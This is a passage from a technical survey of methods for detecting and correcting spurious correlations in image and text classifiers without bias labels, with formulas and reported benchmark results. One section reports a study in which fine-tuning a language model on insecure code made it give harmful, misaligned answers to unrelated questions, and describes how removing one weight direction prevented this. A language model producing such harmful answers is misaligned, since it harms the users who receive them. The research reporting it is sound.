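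Both versions can lower accuracy when the bias is weak. With 20% bias-conflicting examples on Colored MNIST, Vandenhirtz and colleagues got 94.9% from standard training, 85.2% from their own method and 70.2% from Learning from Failure. A weaker correlation makes colour less dominant early in training, so the biased network probably learns some of the digits too, and the weights then shift the second network's training away from easy, informative examples. The algorithm has no check that would detect this. Learning from Failure is also sensitive to its settings, even though it has no stopping epoch to choose. *Just Train Twice* reports that its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 78.0% with settings chosen by worst-group accuracy and 44.1% with settings chosen by average accuracy.

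### Splitting the examples where the fit differs most

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use the reference model's confidence as well as its errors. They divide the training examples into two parts, called environments, so that the model's fit differs as much as possible between them. They then train a new model to do well in both.

To measure the fit in one part, they multiply all the reference model's outputs $f(x_i)$ by a number $w$ and compute how the loss would change as $w$ moves away from 1:

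$$D=\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell\big(w f(x_i),y_i\big)\;\Big|_{w=1}$$

Here $q_i$ is the probability that example $i$ belongs to this part, and $1-q_i$ is the probability that it belongs to the other. If $D$ is zero, the model is about as confident as it should be on these examples. If $D$ is negative, more confidence would lower the loss, and if it is positive, less confidence would. The algorithm keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts the $q_i$ by gradient ascent to increase $|D|$.

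Suppose the reference model uses only the background and gives a probability of 95% to the kind of bird usually found there. Its output is then $+2.94$ or $-2.94$. With the logistic loss, each bias-aligned example contributes a derivative of $-2.94\times0.05=-0.147$, and each bias-conflicting one contributes $+2.94\times0.95=+2.80$. If 95% of the examples are bias-aligned, the contributions cancel over the whole training set and roughly cancel in any random half. Putting all the bias-aligned examples in one part and all the bias-conflicting ones in the other gives $D=-0.14$ and $D=+0.14$. Any mixing brings both values closer to zero, so the best split is the one that fully separates the two groups, which is what the user is looking for.

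On Waterbirds, Creager and colleagues passed the two parts to Group DRO as if they were known groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% using the true groups. On a large set of online comments, where the task is to recognize toxic ones, they replaced the gradient ascent with a faster rule. The two parts were then the reference model's errors and its correct predictions, a split the method can produce when the reference model is very confident. Worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%.

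The method's success depends on what the reference model has learned. Creager and colleagues varied this on a two-class version of Colored MNIST by flipping some of the labels at random. With 25% of the labels flipped, digit shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time and colour 85%, so standard training favours colour. On test data with the colours reversed, standard training scored 13.8% and the new method 68.4%, close to the 75% ceiling set by the flipped labels. With fewer than 10% flipped, shape predicted the label better than colour, so standard training did well. The new method failed because it split the data by shape and then trained a second model to ignore shape. When they hand-coded the reference model to use only colour, the method worked at every noise level. On Waterbirds, they also found that a partly trained reference model worked better than a fully trained one, so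 someone still has to choose when to stop training it.

### Keeping the reference model from memorizing

Hu, Tu and Sang (2023), in *Echoes*, tested these reference models on photographs by training networks on CelebA and UrbanCars for 30 epochs, some with cross-entropy and others with the generalized loss. The generalized loss delays memorization of the bias-conflicting training examples but doesn't reliably prevent it. Both kinds of network gradually learned these examples, and on CelebA the cross-entropy network ended with almost no errors on them.

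Stopping after one or two epochs has the opposite problem, since the network hasn't fully learned the bias yet. There are so many bias-aligned examples that even a low error rate on them puts a lot of them in the error set. In UrbanCars, for example, a 5% error rate on the 7,220 images that agree with both biases would add about 360 images to the error set, while only 780 images conflict with at least one bias.

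Hu and colleagues therefore train the reference model for longer, but after each epoch they multiply the weight of every example it gets wrong by a factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, an example that the model gets wrong six times keeps only 1/64 of its original weight. Bias-conflicting examples thus have less and less influence on training, and the model has less chance to memorize them. The second model uses the inverses of the final example weights, so the same example would count 64 times. To avoid discarding a class that the model hasn't learned yet, they lower weights only in classes whose error rate is below a threshold.

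The approach relies on the bias being learnable from part of the data. Hu and colleagues checked this by training on a random 20% of UrbanCars, which reduced accuracy on bias-aligned test images only from 92.4% to 85.2%. The approach adds two settings and can reinforce early mistakes. If the model gets a bias-aligned example wrong a few times early on, the example's weight falls, which makes the model less likely to learn it later. Another way to limit memorization is to train only a linear classifier on features that a network has learned without class labels.

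### Perturbing a finished model

All of these methods try to catch or prolong a temporary phase of training. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) instead starts from a fully trained network, which classifies nearly all of its training images correctly. Kumar's idea is that the network classifies bias-aligned examples by a rule that thousands of images share but fits bias-conflicting ones individually, and that individual fits are more fragile. The method blurs each training image and records whether the predicted class changes, which takes two predictions per image and no additional training.

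On Waterbirds, the prediction changed for 70.7% of landbirds on water and 69.6% of waterbirds on land, but for 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. The test flagged 462 images. Of these, 169 (37%) were bias-conflicting, which is 70% of all the bias-conflicting images. By the approximate counts above, the error set of *Just Train Twice* contains 49% of the bias-conflicting images, and 46% of the images in that set are bias-conflicting.

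Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained with all four subsets equally represented. This raised the share of waterbirds on land among the images the network sees from 1.2% to about 13%. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for the same procedure with the true groups. The method therefore gave most of the benefit of bias labels without requiring them or a stopping epoch.

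The evidence is thin because Kumar tested only one blur strength, about a tenth of the image's width, in one run on one dataset. Blurring removes fine detail and leaves coarse structure and colour, so on Waterbirds it damages the bird more than the background. The flips may therefore partly show which images the network classifies by the bird's details, whether or not it has memorized those images. If the bias were a fine texture or a small hospital marker, blurring would remove the bias itself, and the bias-aligned examples might flip instead. A user who suspects such a bias would need a different perturbation, and choosing it requires some idea of what the bias is.

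### Trees of classifiers

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) makes the sorting a permanent part of the classifier. The method first trains a network with one output per class, then replaces each label according to whether the network got the example right. A waterbird it classified correctly becomes "waterbird, easy" and one it got wrong becomes "waterbird, hard". The network gets a separate output branch for each new label and trains again, with more capacity for the hard branches. Another round would divide each of the four branches in two. To classify a new image, the network picks the branch with the highest output, which gives both a class and a guess about whether the image is easy or hard. Unlike an error set, the network can therefore sort new images without their true labels.

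They also derive how pure the hard branches should be. Let $\alpha$ be the share of bias-aligned examples, as before, and let $\varepsilon$ be the share of examples on which the first network's prediction does not follow the bias. With two classes, the share of bias-conflicting examples among the errors is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon\alpha+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)}.$$

For $\alpha=0.95$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, bias-conflicting examples make up 72% of the error set. Their share falls to 50% for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and to 32% for $\varepsilon=0.10$, so even a reference model that rarely departs from the bias produces an error set with many bias-aligned examples. A stronger correlation also lowers the share. With $\alpha=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, it is 33%, because there are fewer bias-conflicting examples to find and more bias-aligned ones to get wrong.

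To choose the tree's depth, Garg and colleagues group the validation images by the branch the network assigns them to and compute the accuracy of the worst branch. They stop deepening the tree when this accuracy falls below its previous best by more than chance would explain. They also use it to choose the other settings, so the whole procedure needs no bias labels.

Compared with standard training, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 88.0% on Waterbirds and from 40.3% to 86.1% on CelebA. Average accuracy fell from 97.3% to 92.8% on Waterbirds and from 95.7% to 88.4% on CelebA, a considerable loss if most future images will resemble the training data. The method gave no improvement on a set of handwritten digits where the difficult group was a rare digit (93.7%, against 93.9% for standard training).

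The branches mostly matched the true groups. The "landbird, hard" branch received 82% of the landbirds on water, and the "blond, hard" branch received 73% of the blond men. But the "blond, easy" branch received only 74% of the blond women. If the same rates hold in the training set, the "blond, hard" branch could contain up to 5,900 blond women alongside about 1,000 blond men. Garg and colleagues warn that when groups are severely imbalanced, a small rate of misrouting can swamp the group that the branch is meant to isolate.

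### One-epoch models and pruning

Methods designed for real bias labels can also use proxy labels from a reference model. In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, de Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) look for a less biased network inside one that has already been trained. They keep its weights fixed and attach a switch to each neuron or filter (a unit that detects one pattern across the image). They then train only the switches, giving more weight to the bias-conflicting examples and penalizing any information about the bias that remains in the embedding. Switching units off also reduces the computation needed to run the network.

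Most of their results rely on true bias labels, but predictions from a crude reference model can be good enough to replace them. In one experiment on CelebA, they used the predictions of a second network trained for a single epoch. Accuracy on a test set without the correlation rose from 76.5% to 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with the true labels. The smaller network needed about half as much computation.

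However, the 87.5% is an average over the three best runs, and validation data was used to choose among versions of the switches. Without that choice, the average was 85.1%. The single epoch of training also came from *Just Train Twice*, which had selected it for CelebA using bias labels. A user with a new dataset would have no previously selected number of epochs to copy.

### Mislabelled and merely difficult examples

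An example can be difficult for a biased model without conflicting with the bias. If someone has mislabelled a gull over the sea as "landbird", the reference model will disagree with the label very confidently, just as it does for a correctly labelled gull in a forest. A few such mistakes are enough to do damage. Waterbirds has 240 bias-conflicting training images, so if 5% of all its labels were wrong, it would have about as many mislabelled images as bias-conflicting ones.

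Ahn and Yun (2022), in *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing*, added wrong labels to the training data and ran the published code for Just Train Twice and Learning from Failure. Even a small share of wrong labels made both methods perform worse than standard training. The methods gave mislabelled bias-aligned examples scores that overlapped with those of correctly labelled bias-conflicting examples, so they emphasized both groups.

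Cleaning the labels first doesn't solve the problem, because the usual cleaning methods also treat difficulty as a sign that a label is wrong. Ahn and Yun found that these methods removed nearly all the mislabelled examples but also many bias-conflicting ones. When they first gave the bias-conflicting examples 50 times the usual weight, the cleaning methods kept them. They concluded that rebalancing should come before cleaning and should use a score that ignores the label.

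They score each example by the *entropy* of the reference model's prediction, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. A prediction of 99% to 1% has an entropy of 0.056, and one of 60% to 40% has 0.673. They first train the reference model mainly on examples with low loss, which are mostly bias-aligned and correctly labelled. Its predictions are then confident for the gull over the sea, whatever its label, and less certain for the gull in the forest, where the bird and the background point to different classes. They then train the final model on examples sampled in proportion to their entropy, using a method that tolerates wrong labels. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples and 10% of the labels redrawn at random (about nine wrong labels for every bias-conflicting example), accuracy rose from 39.2% with standard training to 91.8%.

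The entropy score works only if the reference model has learned a little of the core feature, which the usual methods for training such a model, such as Learning from Failure, try to prevent. A model that relied on the background alone would be as confident about a gull in a forest as about a sparrow in a forest, so its entropy would be the same for both.

A user who can add bias labels to a small set of examples can learn the example weights from that set instead of from a reference model's errors, as *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* does. Flipping up to 40% of the class labels in the rest of the data reduced the method's worst-group accuracy only slightly, but the small set has to have correct labels.

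Some tasks are difficult even with correct labels. *Just Train Twice* includes a test on sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" are the bias, since they are common in contradictions. The worst group made up 1.0% of the training data and only 2.2% of the error set. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 67.9% to 72.6%. However, almost all the examples in the error set were there for reasons other than the bias, so a user looking for a common theme among them would probably not find it.

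### Choosing a method

With about a hundred bias-labelled validation images, *Just Train Twice* is a reasonable first choice because it is simple and its failures are easy to inspect. Without such images, the blur test is the easiest to try on an existing network, but the tree has been tested more widely. If many class labels are likely to be wrong, a score that does not use them is safer than any error set.

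| Method | What sorts the examples | What the user must choose | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* | Errors of an early network | Stopping epoch, upweighting factor | Error set nearly empty, or mostly one class |
| Nam and colleagues | Loss of a deliberately biased network | Strength $q$ of the loss | Accuracy below standard training, especially with a weak bias |
| Creager and colleagues | Difference in fit between two parts | Reference model | Final model ignores the core feature |
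| Hu and colleagues | Repeated errors over many epochs | Reduction factor, error threshold | Ordinary examples lose their weight early |
| Kumar | Predictions that change under blur | Type and strength of perturbation | Flips concentrated on bias-aligned examples |
| Garg and colleagues | Errors in successive rounds | Settings, by accuracy of the worst branch | Hard branch filled by a large easy group |
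| Ahn and Yun | Uncertainty of the reference model | Length of initial training, loss cut-off | Similar entropy for nearly all examples |

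## Turning errors and gradients into a direction, and naming it

Many images in an error set can be there for reasons unrelated to the bias. To find what the others have in common, a user can fit a simple rule to the errors and study the rule instead of the images. Jain and colleagues do this with the errors of an ordinary, fully trained classifier, so they need no reference model. Other researchers look at gradients, or at how training changed the classifier's weights.

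### A boundary between right and wrong predictions

The procedure of Jain and colleagues has six steps:

1. Run the trained classifier on held-out images, since it makes too few errors on the training images, and mark each prediction as right or wrong.
2. Compute the CLIP embedding of each image, standardize each coordinate and scale the vector to length 1.
3. For each class, fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), a simple classifier that looks for the flat boundary that best separates the right predictions from the wrong ones.
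4. Take the vector perpendicular to this boundary as the direction.
5. Measure how well the boundary sorts images that were not used to fit it.
6. Look at the images and captions that lie furthest along the direction.

The SVM for a class minimizes

$$\frac12\|w\|^2+C\sum_i\max\big(0,\;1-t_i(w\cdot z_i+b)\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, and $t_i$ is $+1$ if the classifier got the image right and $-1$ if it got it wrong. The sum penalizes images that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The first term keeps the weights small, which favours a wide gap between the two sides, and $C$ sets the balance between the two aims. Errors are usually rarer than correct predictions, so the fit gives them more weight to make the two kinds count equally.

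The score $w\cdot z+b$ stays the same when an embedding moves parallel to the boundary and changes fastest along $w$. The direction is therefore $v=w/\|w\|$, and the images with the lowest scores are the most typical mistakes. A flat boundary can't fit a separate reason for each mistake, so it has to rely on something many of them share. It also gives each class only one direction, even if two biases cause its errors.

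Jain and colleagues tested this on CelebA with age as the label and gender as the bias. They selected the training images so that old men outnumbered old women four to one, and young women outnumbered young men by the same ratio. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of the images that the SVMs placed on the error side. The SVMs identified these two groups more consistently than the network's own confidence, Learning from Failure, or an early-stopped network did. The held-out set contained equal numbers of all four groups, which a user without bias labels could not arrange. When the held-out set had the same skew as the training set, the directions still captured gender, although the SVMs had fewer informative errors to learn from.

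### Measuring the strength of the pattern

The user can judge whether the direction describes a real pattern from the accuracy in step 5. Jain and colleagues use *balanced accuracy*, the average of two shares: the errors that the SVM places on the error side, and the correct predictions that it places on the other side. Random guessing gives 50%. They measure it by cross-validation, fitting the SVM on one part of the held-out images and testing it on the rest, then swapping the parts.

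Even a perfect direction falls well short of 100%. In the CelebA test, the network correctly classified 54.2% of old women and 90.4% of old men. If these rates also held in the held-out set, which had 1,795 images of each, the "old" class would divide as follows:

| | Classified wrongly | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Old women | 822 | 973 |
| Old men | 172 | 1,623 |

A boundary that separated women from men perfectly would correctly identify 822 of the 994 errors (83%) and 1,623 of the 2,596 correct predictions (63%), for a balanced accuracy of 73%. This score is limited because the classifier relies only partly on gender and still gets more than half of the old women right.

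The score is therefore more useful for comparisons than as an absolute grade. When Jain and colleagues strengthened the correlation between age and gender in the training data, the score rose. They found a similar pattern on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes, each made up of five narrower ones. They removed 75% of one narrow class from each broad class. In the broad classes with higher scores, a larger share of the errors came from that narrow class.

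### Finding words for a direction

Since CLIP also embeds text, a user can score captions along the direction too. A plain comparison would work poorly because the captions "a photo of a person" and "a photo of a person with a moustache" share most of their content. Jain and colleagues therefore choose a reference caption that fits every image in the class and score only what the additional words contribute:

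$$\hat c=\frac{c-r}{\|c-r\|},$$

where $c$ is the embedding of the candidate caption and $r$ that of the reference. Dividing by the length puts captions on the same footing whether the additional words change the embedding a little or a lot. The candidate with the lowest SVM score becomes the name of the failure.

For CelebA, the roughly 300 candidate captions each combined an age, a noun ("person", "man" or "woman") and a facial attribute. The best three captions for errors in the "young" class all described a man, with no beard, a slightly open mouth or a smile. The best three for the "old" class all described a young woman, with an oval face, heavy makeup or brown hair. The recurring words serve as the direction's name, and the facial attributes are mostly incidental. "Young" can't be literally true of images labelled "old", so the direction probably also includes apparent age. An old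 woman who looks young is especially easy to misclassify.

On CIFAR-100, the candidates for each broad class were the names of its five narrow classes. The right name came first for 80% of the broad classes and in the top two for 95%. This is well above the 20% and 40% expected from guessing, but the method only had to choose from a list that included the right name. The CelebA candidates also included the words for the planted bias. On a new dataset, a bias missing from the list will get the name of the closest candidate.

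Domino, an earlier method, groups the errors into clusters and picks the caption closest to each cluster's centre. According to *CB-SLICE* (2026), several other methods find such clusters without explaining them. In the comparison by Jain and colleagues, Domino's captions for one cluster of errors mentioned the actress Carole Lombard, the singer Tina Turner and "her debut album". These captions also point to women, but the user has to infer this.

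A newer approach replaces the list of captions with a generative model. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) subtracts the average embedding of the class from each image's embedding, which serves much the same purpose as subtracting the reference caption. It then clusters the results, gives a collage of each cluster to a model that can describe images, and asks for five words in order of importance. This can produce a name that nobody had thought of. However, the describing model receives only the images, so it may name a feature the images share that has no effect on the classifier.

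A user can also illustrate the direction with generated pictures instead of describing it in words. Some image generators start from CLIP embeddings, so Jain and colleagues rotated the embedding of "a photo of a cat" towards the error end of the direction and generated pictures from the result. The pictures showed white cats on grass, which matched the caption they had found for that class. The classifier did worse on pictures generated this way than on neutral ones.

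Some directions need an expert to name them. When Jain and colleagues applied the procedure to chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs, the images at the error end looked blurrier and darker, probably because of how they were taken. Most patients stand with their backs to the X-ray source, but those too ill to stand are usually X-rayed from the front, which gives a less clear picture. These front-to-back images made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images on the error side of the boundary. From these shares, the error rate was about 18% on front-to-back images and 9% on the others. The network may be treating the type of image as a sign of illness, but the images could also be harder to read, or the patients could have other conditions that resemble fluid. The direction doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

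### Whose embedding to use

Fitting the SVM in the classifier's own embedding space, where the classifier makes its decisions, worked poorly when Jain and colleagues tried it. The network had memorized the few old women in its training set, so it represented them differently from old women in held-out images. An SVM fitted to its embeddings of held-out images mostly reproduced the network's confidence. The SVM also marked every training image as a correct prediction, including those from groups the network performed poorly on, so it could not be used to find training examples to upweight. Embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were only slightly worse than CLIP's. The main requirement seems to be that the embedding comes from a network that has not fitted these labels.

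An outside embedding also has drawbacks. CLIP may barely represent a feature that the classifier depends on, such as a small hospital marker. Users also can't subtract a direction in CLIP's space from the classifier's embedding, because the two spaces have different coordinates. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) proposes a compromise. According to the paper, a pattern estimated from the classifier's features alone may mix the bias with noise and ordinary variation between images. The method therefore takes candidate patterns from several networks and tests each one in the embedding space of the classifier that the user wants to correct.

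### Probing a finished classifier with gradients

Vitry and colleagues break the classifier's embeddings into parts, then use gradients on the classifier's mistakes to decide which parts look like a bias. They work entirely in the embedding space but don't fit a boundary there.

To find the parts, they take the held-out images that the classifier assigns to one class, cut them into patches and compute an embedding for each patch. The embeddings come from a layer whose values are never negative. *Non-negative matrix factorization* then approximates the table of patch embeddings $A$ by a product,

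$$A\approx UW^{\top},\qquad U\ge 0,\; W\ge 0.$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept vector, and each row of $U$ gives the amount of every concept in one patch. Since the amounts can't be negative, the factorization represents each patch by adding concepts together, without subtracting any. On Waterbirds, with ten concepts per class, the concepts included open sea, dense vegetation and features of the birds.

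For every held-out image that the classifier gets wrong, they then change the embedding $a$ in the way that would most quickly reduce the loss $L$:

$$a'=a-d\,\nabla_a L .$$

The step from $a$ to $a'$ leaves the classifier's weights fixed, and the aim is to find which concepts it adds or removes. Suppose the class is "waterbird". A waterbird that the classifier missed still looks like a waterbird, so the missing evidence is more likely to be the background, and the step should add water. A landbird mistaken for a waterbird probably has water behind it, so the step should remove the water. The bias score of a concept is the average of two numbers: the net share of missed waterbirds to which the step adds the concept, and the net share of landbirds mistaken for waterbirds from which it removes the concept.

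Suppose there are 40 missed waterbirds and 50 false waterbirds. If the sea concept is present in 4 of the missed waterbirds before the step and 30 after it, the first number is $26/40=0.65$. If it is present in 45 of the false waterbirds before and 15 after, the second is $30/50=0.60$, and the score is about 0.63. A concept for the bird's body might go from 36 to 39 among the missed waterbirds and from 10 to 4 among the false ones, for a score of about 0.10. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as a bias if its score is above 0.55.

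Only linear operations separate this layer from the class scores, so with two classes the gradient always points along the difference between the classifier's weights for them, and only its length depends on the image. The step size is very large ($d=20{,}000$), so the embedding after the step probably reflects the weights much more than the image. A high score therefore means roughly that the weights favour the concept, that missed waterbirds lack it and that false waterbirds have it.

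On Waterbirds, the concepts that scored above 0.55 came mostly from the background. Vitry and colleagues named them by running another image classifier on the patches where each concept was strongest. The labels included several kinds of bamboo for landbirds, and "wave", "sea" and "blue whale" for waterbirds. Suppressing these concepts in the finished classifier raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts lowered it to 43.7%. Vitry and colleagues chose the 0.55 threshold using datasets whose bias they knew, then reused it on CelebA. There, worst-group accuracy was 53.8% after suppressing the identified concepts and 45.4% after suppressing random ones, but the random result varied so much between runs that the comparison is much less convincing than on Waterbirds.

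On Colored MNIST, the concepts matched the colours well, but suppressing them lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the held-out set. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and digit shape overlap in this small network's embeddings, so removing one damages the other. They also found no bias concept for the digit nine, which was usually grey. The network may represent grey as the absence of other colours, which a method that looks for added parts would miss.

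They tested for false alarms using networks trained on digits whose colour was uninformative. The method flags concepts that score above 0.55, and it flagged an average of one or two per network. None scored above 0.7 or correlated with colour, so they conclude that the method doesn't invent biases. But suppressing the flagged concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.3% to 82.4% in one setting and to 75.5% in another, so a user who doesn't know whether the classifier is biased would need a stricter threshold.

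### Following the classifier's weights

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, compare a classifier's weights directly with words, without using errors. They first published the method as ConceptDrift.

They train a single linear layer on top of CLIP's embeddings, with one weight vector per class. Each vector starts as CLIP's embedding of the class name, so the classifier initially assigns an image to the class whose name fits it best. During training, the vector for "fire truck" moves away from the name's embedding and towards whatever helps to identify fire trucks in the dataset, including the firefighters who often stand next to them.

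To find out where the vector has gone, they generate captions for the training images and extract keywords. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove every keyword related to one of the classes. The method scores each remaining concept $c$ for class $k$ by

$$s_k(c)=w_k\cdot M(c)-\min_{k'}\,w_{k'}\cdot M(c),$$

where $w_k$ is the trained weight vector and $M(c)$ is the embedding of the concept. Subtracting the smallest similarity over all classes removes concepts that are equally close to everything. They then sort the scores and keep the concepts before the point where the curve bends most sharply. The result is a list of named concepts, each with its own direction, so no separate naming step is necessary.

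For the fire truck class of ImageNet, the list included "firemen". To test this association, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 images of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen, none containing a fire truck. The classifier recognized the peafowl in all of the first set but in only 5.3% of the second, and it labelled 93.4% of those images as fire trucks. Other networks trained on ImageNet also did worse on the second set (a ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 30.1%), which suggests that the association comes from the dataset and isn't specific to CLIP.

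But a high score doesn't guarantee a large effect. In a classifier of chest X-ray reports, the phrase "chest examination" was associated with the label for healthy patients. Adding it to every report raised the share of healthy reports classified correctly by only 2.1% and lowered the share of other reports classified correctly by only 2.2%.

Despite its original name, the score measures the final weights without subtracting their starting values. "Firemen" is presumably close to "fire truck" in CLIP's space before any training on the dataset, so part of its score may have nothing to do with the dataset. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that they can't formally separate the influence of the dataset from that of the original model. The filter also largely determines what counts as a bias. For offensive online comments, the terms that passed it included "hate" and "troll", which may well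 be part of what makes a comment offensive.

### Reading the total weight change

The same idea can work without a list of concepts. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) studies language models fine-tuned on a narrow task. For example, fine-tuning on insecure code can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, apparently because the model learns the malicious character that the code examples share. In this case, the bias is the malicious character and the core feature is the coding task.

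The total change to one of the model's weight matrices is roughly a sum of gradients, one per example. If every example pushes the model towards the same character, these contributions add up. The contributions of the task are spread over many skills, such as different kinds of vulnerability, so no single direction collects them all. A *singular value decomposition* splits the weight change into pairs of directions, one in the matrix's input and one in its output, ordered by how much of the change each pair accounts for. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues take the first pair, $v_1$ and $u_1$, and prove that it is close to the true pair for the bias, $v_S$ and $u_S$:

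$$|u_1\cdot u_S|\,|v_1\cdot v_S|\;\ge\;1-\frac{2m}{s\sqrt r}-\text{sampling error}.$$

Here $s$ is the average size of the bias's contribution, $m$ is the size of the average task contribution, and $r$ is the number of roughly equal parts into which the task divides. The sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows. If the bias is five times as strong as the task and the task has 25 parts, the right-hand side is 0.92 before sampling error, so the match is close. With the same strengths but only one part, it is 0.60. If the bias and the task are equally strong and the task has four parts, it is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

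Whatever most examples have in common dominates the sum, as in the first gradient step of a linear classifier. In the experiment with insecure code, the ordinarily trained model gave misaligned answers to 4.0% of unrelated questions, excluding incoherent answers. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained the model again without letting its weights change along the first pair, the rate was zero, and the model performed almost as well on the coding task. When they instead used a direction computed from answers that a judge had labelled as aligned or misaligned, the rate was 3.3% after two epochs.

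The decomposition produces a pair of unnamed vectors, and someone still has to work out what they represent. The proof also assumes that the bias is much stronger than the task and that the examples all push the bias in the same direction. An image classifier that learns only one strong core feature would violate the assumption about the task, and the first pair might then represent that feature instead of the bias.

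### What errors and updates tell the user

A direction taken from errors shows where the classifier fails on the held-out images. These failures are real mistakes, so the harm is real, but the cause may be something other than a bias, such as a rare type of animal or a poor photograph. A direction taken from weights or updates shows what the classifier has learned to associate with a class. That association may be harmless, and it may be with the core feature rather than a bias.

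The held-out data matters most for methods that rely on errors. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) points out that these methods can't detect a bias if the held-out set has no bias-conflicting examples. If every held-out waterbird is on water, a classifier that uses only the background makes no errors on waterbirds. A few bias-conflicting examples don't help much. In a held-out set of 1,000 images with two equal classes and 95% agreement, only 25 images in each class conflict with the bias. If the classifier gets 40% of those 25 wrong, the SVM has ten relevant errors from which to estimate a direction with 512 coordinates.

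Păduraru and colleagues tested their method in this situation by removing all bias-conflicting examples from Waterbirds and training the linear layer with a penalty that kept the classes equally similar to each concept on their list. Worst-group accuracy was 57.9%, compared with 43.2% without the penalty and 46.6% with randomly chosen concepts. The list therefore contained useful information that they could not have found from the classifier's errors on such data.

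Analysing the dataset is another option when there are no informative errors. Choi and Lim break images into concepts and count how often each occurs in a class. They found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches and 15% are underwater. These counts show which biases a classifier could learn, but a particular classifier may not have learned them.

If the user already suspects a specific rule, they can build the direction from demonstrations of it. Adila, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Discovering Bias in Latent Space* (2024) for language models that tend to pick the first answer in a multiple-choice question. They gave a model many questions with the first option filled in as the answer, whether or not it was correct, recorded its internal activations, and took the direction along which these varied most. This method requires neither errors nor correct answers,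 but it can only find a bias that someone has guessed.

### Recognizing a bad direction

A balanced accuracy close to 50% usually means that the errors have no common cause that a flat boundary can capture. A slightly higher score can reflect either a real bias or chance. In the X-ray example, a boundary that perfectly separated the two types of image would score only about 60%, because many errors occur in both. But with ten errors, chance moves the score by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so a score of 60% would be weak evidence of a bias. The score is also slightly too high if the user chooses $C$ to maximize it, as Jain and colleagues do. The user can estimate what chance would produce by shuffling the "right" and "wrong" marks, fitting the SVM again and comparing the scores.

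The captions are a second check on the direction. If the top captions mention a hat, narrow eyes and a beard, with no common theme, the direction probably doesn't correspond to anything a person would recognize. Looking at ten or twenty captions helps, because the top one alone will always sound specific. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it appears, because captions built from the same few words overlap anyway. A user can test a name by ranking new images by how well they fit the caption and measuring the classifier's accuracy on the best matches. Jain and colleagues did this on ordinary photographs and found lower accuracy on images that matched the "hard" captions than on those that matched the "easy" ones.

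Extreme images with nothing in common are also a warning sign, but looking only at the extremes can lead someone to miss a real pattern or see the wrong one. Jain and colleagues added noise to 10% of the training images in ImageNet and half of the test images. Across the classes, the images nearest the error end were more likely to be noisy, so the directions had captured the noise. Yet for the tench, a kind of fish, some of the most extreme images were photographs without added noise that showed fish in unusual positions. Someone who looked only at those would have named the wrong problem. Comparing a few dozen images from each end with a random sample from the middle makes this mistake less likely, because a real pattern should become gradually more common along the direction.

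## Correcting and checking a model without bias labels

After finding what a classifier relies on, the user still has to train a better one and check that it is better. Checking is harder, because if 95% of the validation images agree with the bias, ordinary accuracy on them favours a classifier that relies on the bias. Tsirigotis and colleagues use one reference model for both training and checking, in a method they call unsupervised logit adjustment (uLA).

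### A linear probe as the reference model

uLA starts with *self-supervised learning*, which trains a network on images without their class labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues make two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping and blurring it. They train the network to give copies of the same image similar embeddings and copies of different images dissimilar ones. They then freeze the network and use the class labels to train a *linear probe*, a linear classifier on top of the embeddings. The probe's prediction for an image is its proxy bias label.

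A linear probe has too little capacity to memorize the whole training set, and the embeddings seem to represent simple biases more clearly than core features. On Colored MNIST with 1% bias-conflicting examples, a probe trained to predict the digit was right on 27.0% of test images in which digit and colour were unrelated, while one trained to predict the colour was right on 96.0%. On CelebA, the figures were 75.4% for hair colour and 90.6% for gender.

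The alterations determine which biases the probe can expose. If they include random changes of colour, the network may learn to ignore colour, in which case the probe can't reveal a colour bias. Tsirigotis and colleagues checked that their alterations had left the bias in the embeddings, but that check needs bias labels. On Waterbirds, they skipped the self-supervised step and used a network trained on ImageNet's labels. Based on their search for settings, they stopped training the Waterbirds probe after only 50 steps, so they still relied partly on early stopping.

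### Adjusting the scores

The next step is a table of how often each class label $y$ occurs with each probe prediction $b$ in the training set. It gives $\hat p(y\mid b)$, the share of class $y$ among the images with prediction $b$. (In practice, the method adds up the probe's probabilities instead of counting its top predictions.) The final network starts from the self-supervised one and learns by minimizing the cross-entropy of the adjusted probabilities

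$$p_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\exp\big(h_\theta(x)_y+\eta\,\log \hat p(y\mid b(x))\big),$$

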